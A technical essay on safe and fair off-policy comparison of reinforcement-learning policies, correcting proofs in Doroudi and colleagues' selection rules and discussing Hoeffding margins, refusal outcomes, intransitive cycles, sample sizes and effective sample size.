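The proof in the paper's supplement, which writes the confidence level as p = 1 − δ, takes the same route but contains several slips. The range ω appears where Hoeffding's inequality is applied but is missing from the two inequalities for the gap that follow. One of the two error conditions uses the sum of the estimates minus the margin instead of their difference plus the margin. The final bound on the probability of an error is given as "less than p", which at δ = 0.05 would allow errors in up to 95% of logs. It should be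 at most 1 − p. The formal definition of safety also has a relation reversed. As written, with two candidates, it limits how often a rule returns a policy when the other one is *not* better.

Algorithm 2 has the correct margin, so none of this affects the result. But the margin in the proof is too small by a factor of ω. In the two-action example at T = 10, it is 0.04 instead of 0.53. The abridged version that Doroudi and colleagues published in 2018 does not correct the error, because it omits both the safe rule and its proof.

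### Only one direction of error is possible

The proof allows for D̄ being too high and for D̄ being too low, but for any given pair of policies only one of these can cause an error. Suppose that π1 is better, and write Δ for the gap, which is then positive. Overestimating the gap does no harm, because it can only lead the rule to return π1, which is correct. The one possible error is to return π2. That requires D̄ < −β, so D̄ must fall short of its expectation by more than β + Δ, and

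P( return π2 ) ≤ exp( −2n(β + Δ)² / ω² ) < exp( −2nβ² / ω² ) = δ/2

If π2 is better, the same argument applies with the policies swapped. If the two values are equal, neither choice is an error. The printed rule therefore errs with probability at most δ/2 in every case. Someone willing to accept an error probability of δ can replace ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ). At δ = 0.05, this shortens the margin by about 10% and is equivalent to running the printed rule with δ = 0.10.

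Statisticians have made the same point about significance tests. A conventional two-sided test guards against announcing a difference when the true difference is exactly zero, in which case errors in either direction can produce a false alarm. Jones and Tukey (2000), in *A sensible formulation of the significance test*, dismiss an exact zero as unrealistic and obtain a test that is more likely to detect a given difference at the same error probability. Rice and Krakauer (2023), in *Three-Decision Methods*, review a family of methods built on this idea, in which the analyst declares a quantity to be above or below a set value, or makes no decision. Algorithm 2 has the same three outcomes, with the gap as the quantity and zero as the set value. Exact ties between policies may be more plausible than exact zeros in psychology, since two tutoring policies could differ only in ways that do not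 affect learning, but the staff lose nothing by deploying either of two tied policies.

The shorter margin is valid for choosing a policy but not for reporting the size of the gap. An interval around D̄ can miss the true gap on either side, so with ln(1/δ) and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only 90% coverage. Staff who also want a 95% interval for the gap should compute it with ln(2/δ).

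### Separate bounds for each policy

A more familiar procedure puts a lower and an upper bound on each policy's value and picks π1 only if its lower bound is above π2's upper bound. Doroudi and colleagues compare their rule to this procedure, and with Hoeffding's inequality the two are the same apart from the logarithm. The weighted returns of π1 lie in an interval of width w1max × V1max, so a one-sided bound that fails with probability at most γ has a margin of w1max × V1max × √(ln(1/γ)/(2n)). The margin for π2 has the same form. For the lower bound of π1 to exceed the upper bound of π2, D̄ must be larger than the two margins combined, which come to

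ω × √( ln(1/γ) / (2n) )

The result then depends on how the analyst divides δ among the bounds. Giving δ/2 to each of the two bounds in the comparison reproduces β exactly. An analyst who wants all four bounds to hold at once, a lower and an upper one for each policy, would give each δ/4, which would make the logarithm ln(4/δ).

### The two-action example with 1,000 trajectories

In the two-action example, the largest weight is 1.2ᵀ under either candidate and the largest return is 1, so ω = 2 × 1.2ᵀ. The true gap is 0.2 at every T. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margins are as follows.

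| T | Range ω | Margin with ln(1/δ) | Printed margin, ln(2/δ) | Margin with ln(4/δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.112 |
| 5 | 4.98 | 0.193 | 0.214 | 0.233 |
| 10 | 12.38 | 0.479 | 0.532 | 0.580 |

At T = 1, each trajectory has a difference of 0.4 if the action was A and 0 if it was B. The printed rule returns π1 if the log contains at least 258 A's. About 500 are expected, so the rule practically always returns π1. It can never return π2, because no difference is negative. The differences span an interval of width 0.4, which is a sixth of the ω that the rule uses.

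At T = 5 the choice of logarithm matters, because the gap of 0.2 falls between the margins in the table. D̄ has a standard error of about 0.017, so the printed rule returns π1 in about 20% of logs, the version with ln(1/δ) in about 67%, and the version with ln(4/δ) in only about 2%. Errors are very rare in all three versions. The printed rule returns π2 only if D̄ is about 25 standard errors below the true gap, and Hoeffding's inequality alone limits the probability of this to about one in a million. The limit of δ/2 matters only when the gap is close to zero.

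At T = 10 the margin is about 15 standard errors above the gap because it is based on the worst-case range, and in practically every log the rule selects neither policy. Yet the gap is almost nine standard errors from zero, so an analyst who looked at the spread of the differences would have little doubt that π1 is better.

### When "better" means likelier to win a trial

Doroudi and colleagues show that Algorithm 2 with the range given above is not safe by their alternative standard, which defines the better policy as the one more likely to win a trial of fixed size. In their counterexample, π1 always earns 0.0002, while π2 earns 1 with probability 0.49 and 0.0001 otherwise. π2 has by far the higher value, but π1 would win 51% of trials with one trajectory from each policy. The log contains a single trajectory from the behaviour policy, which is worth 1 with probability 0.51. In those 51%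 of logs, the rule with δ = 0.5 returns π2, which is correct by value but an error by the alternative standard.

The remedy is a wider range, ω = (w1max + 1) × V1max + (w2max + 1) × V2max, whose added terms account for the randomness of the trial. Let M̄ be the average return of π1 minus that of π2 in a hypothetical trial whose size is n or a multiple of n. D̄ and M̄ have the same expectation, so by Hoeffding's inequality D̄ − M̄ is below −β with probability at most δ/2. Suppose that π1 is more likely to win. Then M̄ is at least 0 with probability at least one half, independently of the log. The probability that the rule returns π2 and M̄ is at least 0 is therefore at least half the probability that the rule returns π2. Whenever both happen, D̄ − M̄ is below −β, so their joint probability is at most δ/2. The rule therefore returns π2 with probability at most δ.

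This argument needs the 2 in ln(2/δ), so the shorter margin can't be used here. But it doesn't need the extra parameter by which Doroudi and colleagues scale the error level, the probability that the more likely winner wins the trial. In the two-action example at T = 5, the wider range raises the margin from 0.21 to 0.30.

### Why the WIS estimate does not fit the rule

WIS estimates always stay within the range of the observed returns, but the proof fails if the rule uses them with an ω computed from the returns alone, without the enormous weights. *Lecture 15* (Brunskill, 2019) describes the standard recipe for such guarantees, which is to convert the log into n independent and unbiased estimates of a policy's value and then apply a concentration inequality such as Hoeffding's. WIS does not supply such estimates, because all its terms share one random denominator.

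In the problem with the 2-step and 80-step chains, the WIS estimate for πX was higher by 1.96, although πY is by far the better policy. No return exceeds 80, so the difference between the two WIS estimates lies in an interval of width 160. Using that width with 100,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05 would give a margin of 0.69. The estimates would hardly change, because even 100,000 trajectories are far too few for the long chain to affect them, so a rule with this margin would wrongly return πX for almost every log. The correct rule uses an ω of about 10²⁶ and returns neither policy.

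A guarantee for WIS needs its own inequality. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) proves one for one-step problems, where each record has a context, an action and a reward. The lower bound subtracts a term for random error, based on how much the estimate would change if a fresh draw replaced one of the weights. It then multiplies the result by a factor of at most 1 to allow for bias, and subtracts a final term for the randomness of the contexts. The error term and bias factor are computed by repeatedly drawing new actions from the behaviour policy in each recorded context and recalculating the weights. This works because the contexts in a one-step problem do not depend on the actions. In a tutoring session, a different exercise would have led to different later answers, which the log does not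 contain. The proof also assumes that exactly one action in each context earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0.

Kuzborskij and colleagues' method gave tighter bounds and better policy choices in their experiments than the main competing methods did. They designed the bound for large, uneven weights, however, and it can be much looser when the weights are mild. The two-action example at T = 1 meets their assumptions. With 1,000 trajectories and an estimate of 0.6 for π1, their theorem gives a 95% lower bound of about 0.30, while Hoeffding's inequality applied to the IS estimate gives about 0.55.

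## What "No Fair Comparison" means

A selection rule that must always return a policy cannot keep its chance of error below a small δ, because the true gap between the policies can be arbitrarily small. Suppose a tutor makes one decision per student, whether to give a hint, and the return is 1 if the student passes the final test and 0 otherwise. The behaviour policy gives a hint to half the students at random, π1 always gives one, and π2 never does. In one possible world, 80.1% of students pass with a hint and 80% without, so π1 is better. In another, the percentages are reversed, so π2 is better.

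Logs of 1,000 students from these two worlds look almost the same. The probability of any event, including the rule returning π1, differs between the worlds by at most about 0.04. So if the rule returns π1 with probability x in the world where that is right, it returns π1 with probability at least x − 0.04 in the world where that is wrong. Its error probabilities in the two worlds are then 1 − x and at least x − 0.04. These add up to at least 0.96, so one of them is at least 0.48. A larger log would be enough to tell these two worlds apart, but not if the gap were made small enough.

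Rice and Krakauer include "no decision" among the outcomes of a significance test for the same reason. As an effect shrinks, the chance of getting its sign right approaches 50%. A rule that never chooses is safe at every δ but useless. A useful rule has to refuse to choose some of the time, and the two rules that Doroudi and colleagues propose do so on different grounds.

### Refusing before the returns are known

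Before using any returns, the fair rule (Algorithm 1 in the paper) determines whether to compare the policies. If it compares them, it selects the policy with the higher IS estimate, however small the difference.

To see when that is acceptable, suppose π1 is better by a gap of Δ. The higher estimate belongs to π2 only if D̄, the IS estimate for π1 minus the one for π2, falls short of its expectation by at least Δ. By Hoeffding's inequality,

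P( D̄ ≤ 0 ) ≤ exp( −2nΔ² / ω² )

where ω is the range, as before. The right-hand side is at most δ if

ω ≤ Δ × √( 2n / ln(1/δ) )

With δ = 0.5, this is Theorem 6.2, the paper's condition for a fair comparison. Nobody knows Δ, so the user supplies an assumed minimum gap, ε, and Algorithm 1 checks whether

ω ≤ ε × √( 2n / ln(1/δ) )

If the check fails, the rule returns "No Fair Comparison". If the check succeeds and ε is no larger than Δ, the condition also holds with Δ, so the chance of error is at most δ.

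The check passes if ε is at least ω√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), the shorter version of Algorithm 2's margin. In the two-action example with 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, staff who assume that the gap is at least 0.2, which is its true value, get a comparison at T = 1 and T = 5, where this margin is below 0.2, and a refusal at T = 10, where it is far above. Because of the assumption about the gap, Algorithm 1 returns a policy from every log at T = 5, almost always the better one, while Algorithm 2 as printed returns one from about 20% of logs.

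Doroudi and colleagues liken the check to a power analysis, which researchers use before a study to calculate how much data they need to detect an effect of a given size. Algorithm 2 is more like the hypothesis test done afterwards, since it uses the returns. Algorithm 1 outputs "No Fair Comparison" when a log of this size could not reliably reveal a gap of ε between policies so far from the behaviour policy, whereas Algorithm 2 does so when the two estimates differ by less than the margin.

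The published descriptions of Algorithm 1 misstate the requirements for its two settings, ε and δ. The 2017 paper says the algorithm is fair if ε is at least the true gap and δ is at least 0.5, and that a δ above 0.5 gives a stronger guarantee. Both inequalities should be reversed. In the one-step example where the worse policy had the higher IS estimate 90% of the time, ω is 11 and the gap is 0.81. With one trajectory and δ = 0.5, any ε above 6.48 passes the check. An ε of 6.5 therefore passes and meets the 2017 requirement, yet the rule chooses the worse policy in 90% of logs. Raising δ to 0.9 weakens the guarantee, because an ε of 2.53 is then enough to pass. The 2018 abridgement gives the correct requirement, ε at most the gap and δ at most 0.5, but the sentences that follow it keep the old wording.

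Doroudi and colleagues remark in both versions that the user may also read ε as a tolerable loss in value, and this still holds after the correction. If the true gap is at least ε, the rule errs with probability at most δ. If the gap is smaller, the rule may err far more often, but each error loses less than ε. Either way, the policy it returns is within ε of the better one with probability at least 1 − δ. A cautious user should set ε to the smallest difference worth caring about, before looking at the estimates.

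### How often a returned policy is wrong

The overall error is the probability that the rule returns the worse policy, counting a refusal as a non-error. The conditional error is the probability that the rule returned the worse policy, given that it returned a policy. The conditional error equals the overall error divided by the decision rate.

For Algorithm 1 they are the same. Its check uses only n, ε, δ and the largest possible weights and returns, none of which depends on what the log contains. So for a given problem, it outputs "No Fair Comparison" either for every log or for none, and if for none, the decision rate is 1.

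Algorithm 2 accepts only some logs, and those logs are not typical. The table shows the effect in the hint problem, where ω = 4 and the margin is 0.172 with 1,000 students and δ = 0.05. It gives approximate probabilities when 80% of students pass without a hint and the hint raises that rate by the gap. The last column is for Algorithm 1 with ε = 0.16, just enough to pass its check.

| True gap | Algorithm 2 returns π1 (right) | Algorithm 2 returns π2 (wrong) | Conditional error, Algorithm 2 | Error, Algorithm 1 |
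|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.13% | 0.12% | 47% | 49% |
| 0.01 | 0.23% | 0.07% | 24% | 42% |
| 0.05 | 1.8% | 0.006% | 0.3% | 19% |
| 0.10 | 11% | 0.0002% | 0.001% | 4% |
| 0.16 | 43% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.3% |

The overall error of Algorithm 2 stays far below 5% throughout. Its conditional error approaches one half as the gap shrinks, because only a very unusual log can then push the estimates past the margin, and such logs favour either policy about equally. Algorithm 1 meets its guarantee at a gap of 0.16 but not at 0.01, where its assumption is false.

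Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, found the same pattern in a published survey of 2,972 people, which reported that attractive parents have more daughters. The estimated difference was 8 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.3. If the true difference were 0.1 points, a study of that size would give a significant result in the right direction 2.7% of the time and in the wrong direction 2.3% of the time. The conditional error, the share of significant results in the wrong direction, would then be 46%. It would be 19% if the true difference were 1 point, and about one in a million if the study had 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result.

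Gelman and Carlin also calculate that a significant estimate overstates the effect by an average factor of 77 when the true effect is 0.1 points, and 8 when it is 1 point. Algorithm 2 also overstates small gaps when it makes a choice. In the hint problem, it returns π1 only if the estimated gap exceeds 0.172, so if the true gap is 0.01, every estimate that leads it to choose π1 is at least 17 times too large. The staff should not quote the estimated gap as the improvement to expect.

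With skewed weights, the conditional error of Algorithm 2 can be well above one half. Suppose π1 always takes an action that earns 1, π2 always takes one that earns 0.9, and the behaviour policy takes π2's action with probability 0.02. The largest weighted returns are 1.02 for π1 and 45 for π2, so ω = 46.02, and with two trajectories and δ = 0.05 the margin is 44.2. D̄ exceeds this margin in magnitude only when both trajectories contain π2's action, which makes D̄ equal to −45. The rule then returns π2, the worse policy. This happens in only one log in 2,500, but it is the only case in which the rule makes a choice, so every choice it makes from two trajectories is wrong. It cannot return π1 from any log of fewer than about 3,750 trajectories, because D̄ never exceeds 1.02.

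No rule can avoid this entirely. If a rule sometimes chooses when the policies are tied, it must pick one of them at least half the times it chooses. If the other policy were very slightly better, these probabilities would barely change, so about half or more of the rule's choices would be wrong. To guarantee a low conditional error, the user must assume either a minimum gap, as in Algorithm 1, or a distribution of plausible gaps, as a Bayesian would.

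Whether the staff need such a guarantee depends on how much harm an error does. Rice and Krakauer assign a loss of 1 to a wrong sign and α/2 to no decision, where α is the significance level. Under these losses, a test is worse than never deciding if more than α/2 of its decisions are wrong, which for a standard test at the 5% level happens when its power is below 12%. Algorithm 2 easily fails this standard in the hint problem with a gap of 0.01. But the standard assigns the same loss to every wrong sign, however small the effect, and choosing the wrong tutor there means one fewer pass per hundred students. Algorithm 2's conditional error in the hint problem is high only where a wrong choice does little harm, which is a good argument for accepting the overall guarantee. The argument is weaker if switching tutors is itself expensive, because the staff may then pay for a switch with no benefit,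 based on a choice little better than a coin toss.

An organisation that makes many comparisons can judge a method by its results across all of them. *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence* (Koul, Phielipp and Fern, 2022) scores methods for comparing policies by coverage, the share of questions on which a method's confidence is high enough for it to answer, and selective risk, its average error on those questions. A curve of risk against coverage shows how the average error changes as the method answers more questions. Near-ties have little effect on selective risk because the method rarely answers them. If half of an organisation's comparisons had the hint problem's gap of 0.01 and half had a gap of 0.10, under 1% of the policies that Algorithm 2 returned would be wrong, because nearly all of them would come from comparisons with the wider gap.

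### What a refusal leaves open

Statisticians have long warned against reading a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Robinson and Wainer, following Jones and Tukey, recommended concluding instead that the sign of the difference is "not yet determined". Gelman (2023), in *on the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing*, objects to the other half of their advice, that a significant result does determine the sign, for which the table above gives some support. "Not yet determined" describes a refusal well. In the two-action example, the values are 0.6 and 0.4, yet Algorithm 2 refuses practically every log at T = 10.

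A refusal limits the gap, but usually only loosely. The true gap lies within β of D̄ with probability at least 1 − δ, and a refusal means that D̄ lies within β of zero. When both hold, the gap is at most 2β in either direction. This limit is 0.34 for the hint problem. At T = 10 it is 1.06, which is uninformative because policies with values between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. To conclude that two policies are nearly equal, the staff would need the whole interval around D̄ to fit inside a band they consider negligible, which requires a small β.

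Besides sampling error, a lack of data on some treatments can be a reason to withhold a ranking. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, examined ICU-Sepsis, a simulated benchmark built from intensive-care records. Many treatments were given too rarely for the records to show their effects. For each policy, they calculated the lowest and highest survival rates consistent with the data on common treatments, and they ranked a pair only if one policy's lowest rate was above the other's highest. This rule ranked 6.6% of the pairs in which at least one policy used a rare treatment. The remaining pairs are undecided rather than tied, because the two policies' survival rates could still differ widely. A policy that picks treatments at random, for example, could have a survival rate anywhere between 0.8% and 99.7%.

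As with ε in Algorithm 1, adding an assumption would settle more pairs. If we assume that rare treatments are no better than the common ones they replace, the share of settled pairs rises to 46.3%. But Alif and colleagues found that allowing for even a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit cuts the share to 24.9%.

After a refusal, the obvious course is to keep the current policy. Thomas and colleagues built this into their method for improving policies, which returns "No Solution Found" when no candidate passes its test. The staff can also estimate the behaviour policy's value from the log without any weights. However, if one of the candidates is much better, keeping the current policy means missing that improvement.

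The staff can also collect more data or accept a higher δ. How much a higher δ helps depends on how close the result was to a decision, because the margin depends on δ only through the square root of a logarithm. Raising δ from 0.05 to 0.20 shrinks the margin by 21%. In the two-action example at T = 5, that raises the decision rate from about 20% to about 97%. At T = 10, even δ = 0.5 leaves a margin of 0.33 against a gap of 0.2, and the rule still returns "No Fair Comparison" for almost every log. The staff have to fix δ before they see the estimates. If they keep raising it until the rule picks a policy, neither the original level nor the final one describes their chance of error. Testing a new pair of candidates on the same log can also raise the chance of error, since Thomas and colleagues point out that two tests at level δ can have a combined error of 2δ.

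Another option is to change the candidates. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against deploying a candidate whose behaviour the log covers poorly until more data arrive or the candidate is moved closer to the behaviour policy. Moving it closer shrinks the weights, but also shrinks the gap. In the two-action example, moving both candidates halfway to the behaviour policy, to probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, cuts the margin at T = 10 from 0.53 to 0.22 and the gap from 0.2 to 0.1. The margin shrinks proportionally more than the gap, but at more than twice the gap it is still too large to decide between the candidates.

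For one-step problems, a refusal can apply to only some students. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses half of the data to find the policy with the highest estimated value and all the policies that come close to it. It modifies each of these close policies to act only where it agrees with the top policy and abstain elsewhere. It then uses the other half of the data to choose among the modified policies, with a bonus for abstaining. A tutor built this way could follow the new policy for students on whom the chosen policy acts, and the old one for the rest.

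### When the better policy is the likelier winner

So far, "better" has meant higher value. Doroudi and colleagues also consider another meaning, in which the better policy is the one more likely to earn the higher return in a trial of fixed size. The two meanings agree if both policies' returns have symmetric distributions, but they can favor different policies when one policy earns much of its value on rare occasions.

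The size of this imagined trial need not match the size of the log. Doroudi and colleagues mention a team that has data from 1,000 users but expects to deploy to a million, so the relevant trial has a million users. The trial's size can change which policy wins more often. In the previous section's counterexample, where π2 earns 1 with probability 0.49 and π1 earns almost nothing, π1 wins 51% of trials with one trajectory each, but only 26% of trials with two, because π2 must then fail to earn 1 both times.

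That example is the proof of Theorem 6.6, which states that Algorithm 2 with its ordinary range is not always safe in the head-to-head sense. With that range, the margin is 0.90, and logs that contain the large reward give a D̄ of −0.96, so the rule returns π2. The wider range from Theorem 6.5 raises the margin to 1.73, and the rule returns neither policy. Returning π2 was still a reasonable choice, since π2 is worth 0.49.

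Algorithm 1 has a head-to-head version as well, in Theorem 6.3. In place of a minimum gap in value, the user assumes that the likelier winner would lead the trial by at least ε with probability at least 1 − ρ, for some ρ below 0.5. With ω now standing for the wider range, the comparison is fair if

ω ≤ ε × √( 2n / ln( (1 − ρ)/(0.5 − ρ) ) )

The published proof applies Hoeffding's inequality after conditioning on the trial's result, which the inequality does not allow. The proof can be repaired because the log and the trial are independent. Let π1 be the policy more likely to win the trial, and let M̄ be its lead there. By independence, P(D̄ ≤ 0) × P(M̄ ≥ ε) is the probability that both events happen, in which case D̄ − M̄ is at most −ε. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of that by exp(−2nε²/ω²). Dividing this bound by 1 − ρ shows that the comparison is fair if exp(−2nε²/ω²) is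 at most (1 − ρ)/2, which is slightly easier to satisfy than the published condition. The theorem therefore still holds if its assumption, which as printed requires only that the trial not be close, also specifies which policy leads.

A deeper problem with the head-to-head meaning is the cycle described earlier, in which each of three policies beats the next with probability 0.618. Steinhaus and Trybuła first noticed such cycles in 1959, according to *Intransitive Dice* (2013). In the version with one trajectory each, the policies are worth 1.24, 1 and 1.45. Staff who start with the policy worth 1.45 and always switch to the likelier winner would first move to the one worth 1, losing almost a third of the value, then to the one worth 1.24, and then back to where they began.

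Larger trials do not rule this out. Doroudi and colleagues construct a cycle for every trial size n. One policy rarely earns n + 1 and otherwise earns 0, a second always earns 1, and a third earns n² + n + 1 even more rarely and otherwise earns 0.5. At n = 100, the third policy earns about 49 on average but loses 62% of trials to the policy that always earns 1. Mixing the policies does not produce a winner either. With one trajectory each, a policy that picks among the three with equal probability ties with each of them, and any other mixture is more likely to lose than to win against at least one.

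There is a limit to how lopsided a cycle can be. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand (2020), in *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities*, give the formula for m independent quantities. The weakest link in a cycle of m has a probability of at most

1 − 1 / ( 4 cos²( π/(m + 2) ) )

where π is the number and not a policy. This is 0.618 for three, 2/3 for four, and approaches 0.75 as m grows. Doroudi and colleagues therefore call a rule transitively fair if it is fair and refuses to choose between members of a cycle, and they note that refusing whenever the likelier winner's chance is below 0.75 is enough. For staff who will only ever have three candidates, refusing at 0.618 or below would do.

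A rule cannot check the true chance of winning against 0.75 because nobody knows it, but the independence argument makes this check unnecessary. Let γ be the probability that D̄ − M̄ exceeds the margin in a given direction. If π1 would fail to win the trial with probability s, the rule returns π1 with probability at most γ/s, and the same holds for π2. When neither policy's chance of winning reaches 0.75, the two limits sum to at most γ × (4 + 4/3), or 5.33γ. Setting γ = 3δ/16 keeps the sum within δ. Algorithm 2, with the wider range and with ln(16/(3δ)) in place of ln(2/δ), then returns a policy whose chance of winning is below 0.75 with probability at most δ, and the user doesn't have to guess anything. At δ = 0.05, the new logarithm lengthens the margin by about 13%.

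Using the wider range increases the margin most when the weights are small. In the hint problem, it raises ω from 4 to 6, which makes the margin 50% wider. In the two-action example, the increase is 16% at T = 10 and about 0.01% at T = 50. With long trajectories, staff can therefore have protection under both meanings of "better" with almost no increase in the margin, but the margin is already so wide that the rule will rarely choose a policy.

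## How many trajectories a decision takes

In the two-action example with T = 10, the safe rule selects neither policy for almost every log of 1,000 trajectories, even though π1 is better by 0.2. A large enough log would shrink the margin below that gap, and the staff can calculate the required size from Hoeffding's inequality.

Suppose again that π1 is better by a gap of Δ, and that the staff want the rule to return it with probability at least 1 − η. The rule returns π1 whenever D̄ > β, so it fails to do so only if D̄ falls short of its expectation by at least Δ − β. If the margin is smaller than the gap,

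P( D̄ ≤ β ) ≤ exp( −2n(Δ − β)² / ω² )

The right-hand side is at most η when Δ − β is at least ω√(ln(1/η)/(2n)). Substituting β = ω√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) and solving for n gives

n ≥ ( ω² / (2Δ²) ) × ( √ln(2/δ) + √ln(1/η) )²

The first square root comes from the margin, and the second allows for an estimate that comes out low by chance. Doroudi and colleagues point out that their fairness condition also gives a minimum n. The staff have to supply Δ, as they do ε in the fair rule. If the true gap is larger than Δ, the rule is at least as likely to return the better policy.

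Halving the gap or doubling the range quadruples the number of trajectories required. The error level δ matters much less. With η = 0.2, tightening δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises n by 25%, and tightening it to 0.001 raises n by 59%. Replacing ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ), which is valid for choosing a policy, lowers n by 12%. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* finds the same pattern in most published sample-size results: a factor for how well the data cover the policy, a factor for the complexity of the problem, a power of the trajectory length, 1/ε² and log(1/δ). In the formula above, ω² is the coverage factor, and it can matter more than all the other factors.

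The table applies the formula to the two-action example with δ = 0.05 and η = 0.2. The last column shows the number of trajectories a normal approximation would require, as explained below.

| T | Range ω | Standard deviation of one difference Dᵢ | Trajectories by the formula | Trajectories by a normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.20 | 730 | 8 |
| 10 | 12.4 | 0.71 | 19,500 | 100 |
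| 20 | 76.7 | 1.02 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 50 | 18,200 | 2.01 | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | 790 |
| 100 | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 5.40 | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 5,700 |

Each further step increases the number of trajectories the formula gives by 44%, because ω² grows as 1.44ᵀ. The web-based tutor taught 1,307 students in seven semesters, and at that rate it would take about 52 years to log 19,500 trajectories.

The formula gives a sufficient number of trajectories, but the rule needs fewer. At T = 10, the margin equals the gap at about 7,100 trajectories, where the decision rate is one half. The estimates vary little at that point, so the rate rises steeply, from about 17% at 6,500 trajectories to 80% at 7,600. The formula gives a larger number because it uses Hoeffding's inequality a second time, to allow for a low estimate. In this example, that number is at most about 2.8 times what the rule needs, which is small compared with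 the growth with T.

### Two reasons for a refusal

A rule can refuse because the log contains too little information to tell the policies apart, or because its margin is wider than the information warrants. To separate the two, compare the formula with a calculation based on the actual spread of the differences. If D̄ is roughly normally distributed and σ is the standard deviation of one difference, a test at the same δ and η needs about

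n ≈ 7.85 × σ² / Δ²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution.

In the hint problem with a gap of 0.01, the normal calculation gives about 250,000 students and the formula gives about 810,000. A refusal with 1,000 students is therefore mostly due to a lack of information, at least of the kind that IS estimates can use, and no bound on those estimates would help much. In the two-action example at T = 10, a log of 1,000 trajectories is ten times the normal figure but only a twentieth of the formula's, so a refusal there is due to the bound. With Hoeffding's inequality, the formula always gives at least 2.6 times the normal figure, because a standard deviation can never be more than half the range.

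The excess grows with T because the range depends on the largest possible weight, while the standard deviation depends on the weights' second moment, E[w²]. Under the behaviour policy, each step multiplies the squared weight by 1.44 or 0.64 with equal probability, an average factor of 1.04. The second moment is therefore 1.04ᵀ, or 7.1 at T = 50, while the square of the largest weight is 83 million. Doroudi and colleagues acknowledge that their inequalities are loose and would often lead to refusals. Bounds that use the observed spread can remove part of the excess.

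790 trajectories at T = 50 is not a safe target either, because the calculation used the exact standard deviation, which staff would normally have to estimate from the log. Roughly half of the second moment of π1's weights comes from trajectories with at least 35 A's, which the behaviour policy produces about once in 300 trajectories. A log of 790 usually contains two or three of them, but about one log in fourteen contains none. At T = 100, more than half of the second moment comes from trajectories with at least 69 A's. These occur about once in 11,000 trajectories, so about six in ten logs of 5,700 contain none. The standard deviation estimated from such a log is much smaller than the true value, and the average is still far from normally distributed.

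In the one-step example, when the behaviour policy takes the good action with probability 0.01, about 37% of logs of 100 trajectories do not contain that action. Every difference in those logs is −0.1, so the estimated standard deviation is zero, and a test that relies on this estimate returns the worse policy at any confidence level.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a general result of this kind. Suppose an analyst keeps adding data until the estimated variance of the IS estimate falls below some tolerance. For any small tolerance, there is a sample size by which the analyst will very probably have stopped, and it is the same for every pair of distributions, however far apart. Accurate estimation can require arbitrarily many samples, so a small estimated variance cannot show that the estimate is accurate. In one of their demonstrations, which corresponds to a candidate that picks A with probability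 0.7 at T = 100, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million samples and was a misleading measure of the actual error.

If the log leaves out something the comparison depends on, the range of possible gaps stays wide no matter how many trajectories it contains, and the method may still refuse to choose. Alif and colleagues, who refused to rank most pairs of policies that used rare treatments, tested their criterion on a sepsis simulator with known dynamics. When they also gave it the exact effects of the common treatments, none of the 152,237 rankings it certified was wrong. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) reports that the best ways of refining a data release made the sign of the gap certain for 57% of 144 policy comparisons, against 4–5% for random refinements of the same size.

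### Effective sample size

Analysts often summarise the loss of information from weighting as an effective sample size. This is the number of trajectories, collected by running the candidate itself, that would give an estimate of its value with the same variance as the WIS estimate from the log. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the derivation of the usual approximation,

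n_eff ≈ n / (1 + Var(w)) ≈ (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The first expression needs the true variance of the weights, and the second estimates it from the log. Since the weights average 1, the denominator 1 + Var(w) is their second moment. If all the weights are equal, n_eff is n, and if one weight is far larger than the rest, n_eff is close to 1. In the two-action example, a log of 1,000 trajectories has an n_eff of about 680 at T = 10, 140 at T = 50 and 20 at T = 100.

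Real logs can lose far more of their effective sample size in fewer steps. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) evaluated a treatment policy on the records of 44,894 stroke patients, with only two decisions per patient and six possible treatments. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the total, or about 94 patients, and Rhee ruled out importance sampling. In the standard analysis, which used a fitted model instead, the policy's apparent improvement over the physicians was 0.0069. Even if patients' returns had a standard deviation of only 0.1, detecting a difference that small would take about 1,600 patients treated under the new policy.

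Such losses often occur because the candidate always picks the same action in a given situation. Any trajectory that departs from the candidate's choices even once then has a weight of zero. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) compares importance sampling in this case to keeping only the patients whose treatment happened to match the candidate's choices.

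The approximation has serious flaws. Elvira and colleagues show that it ignores the returns, although the same weights can work well for one reward and very badly for another. The version calculated from the log also never falls below 1, even if the true variance is infinite. In the two-action example at T = 200, a log of 1,000 trajectories is worth 0.4 of a trajectory by the first expression, but at least 1 by the version calculated from the log.

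The worst errors arise when the log contains none of the largest weights. In the problem with the 2-step and 80-step chains, the second expression gives an effective sample size of about 130 for each candidate from a log of 1,000, but the IS estimate for πY is too low by 39.6. The second moment calculated from the policies is about 10²³, so the real effective sample size is practically zero. Staff who can calculate or bound the second moment from the action probabilities should therefore do so, and treat the log's effective sample size as optimistic. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), which fits a curve to the largest weights, also advises against trusting the effective sample size when the fitted tail is heavy enough for the variance to be infinite.

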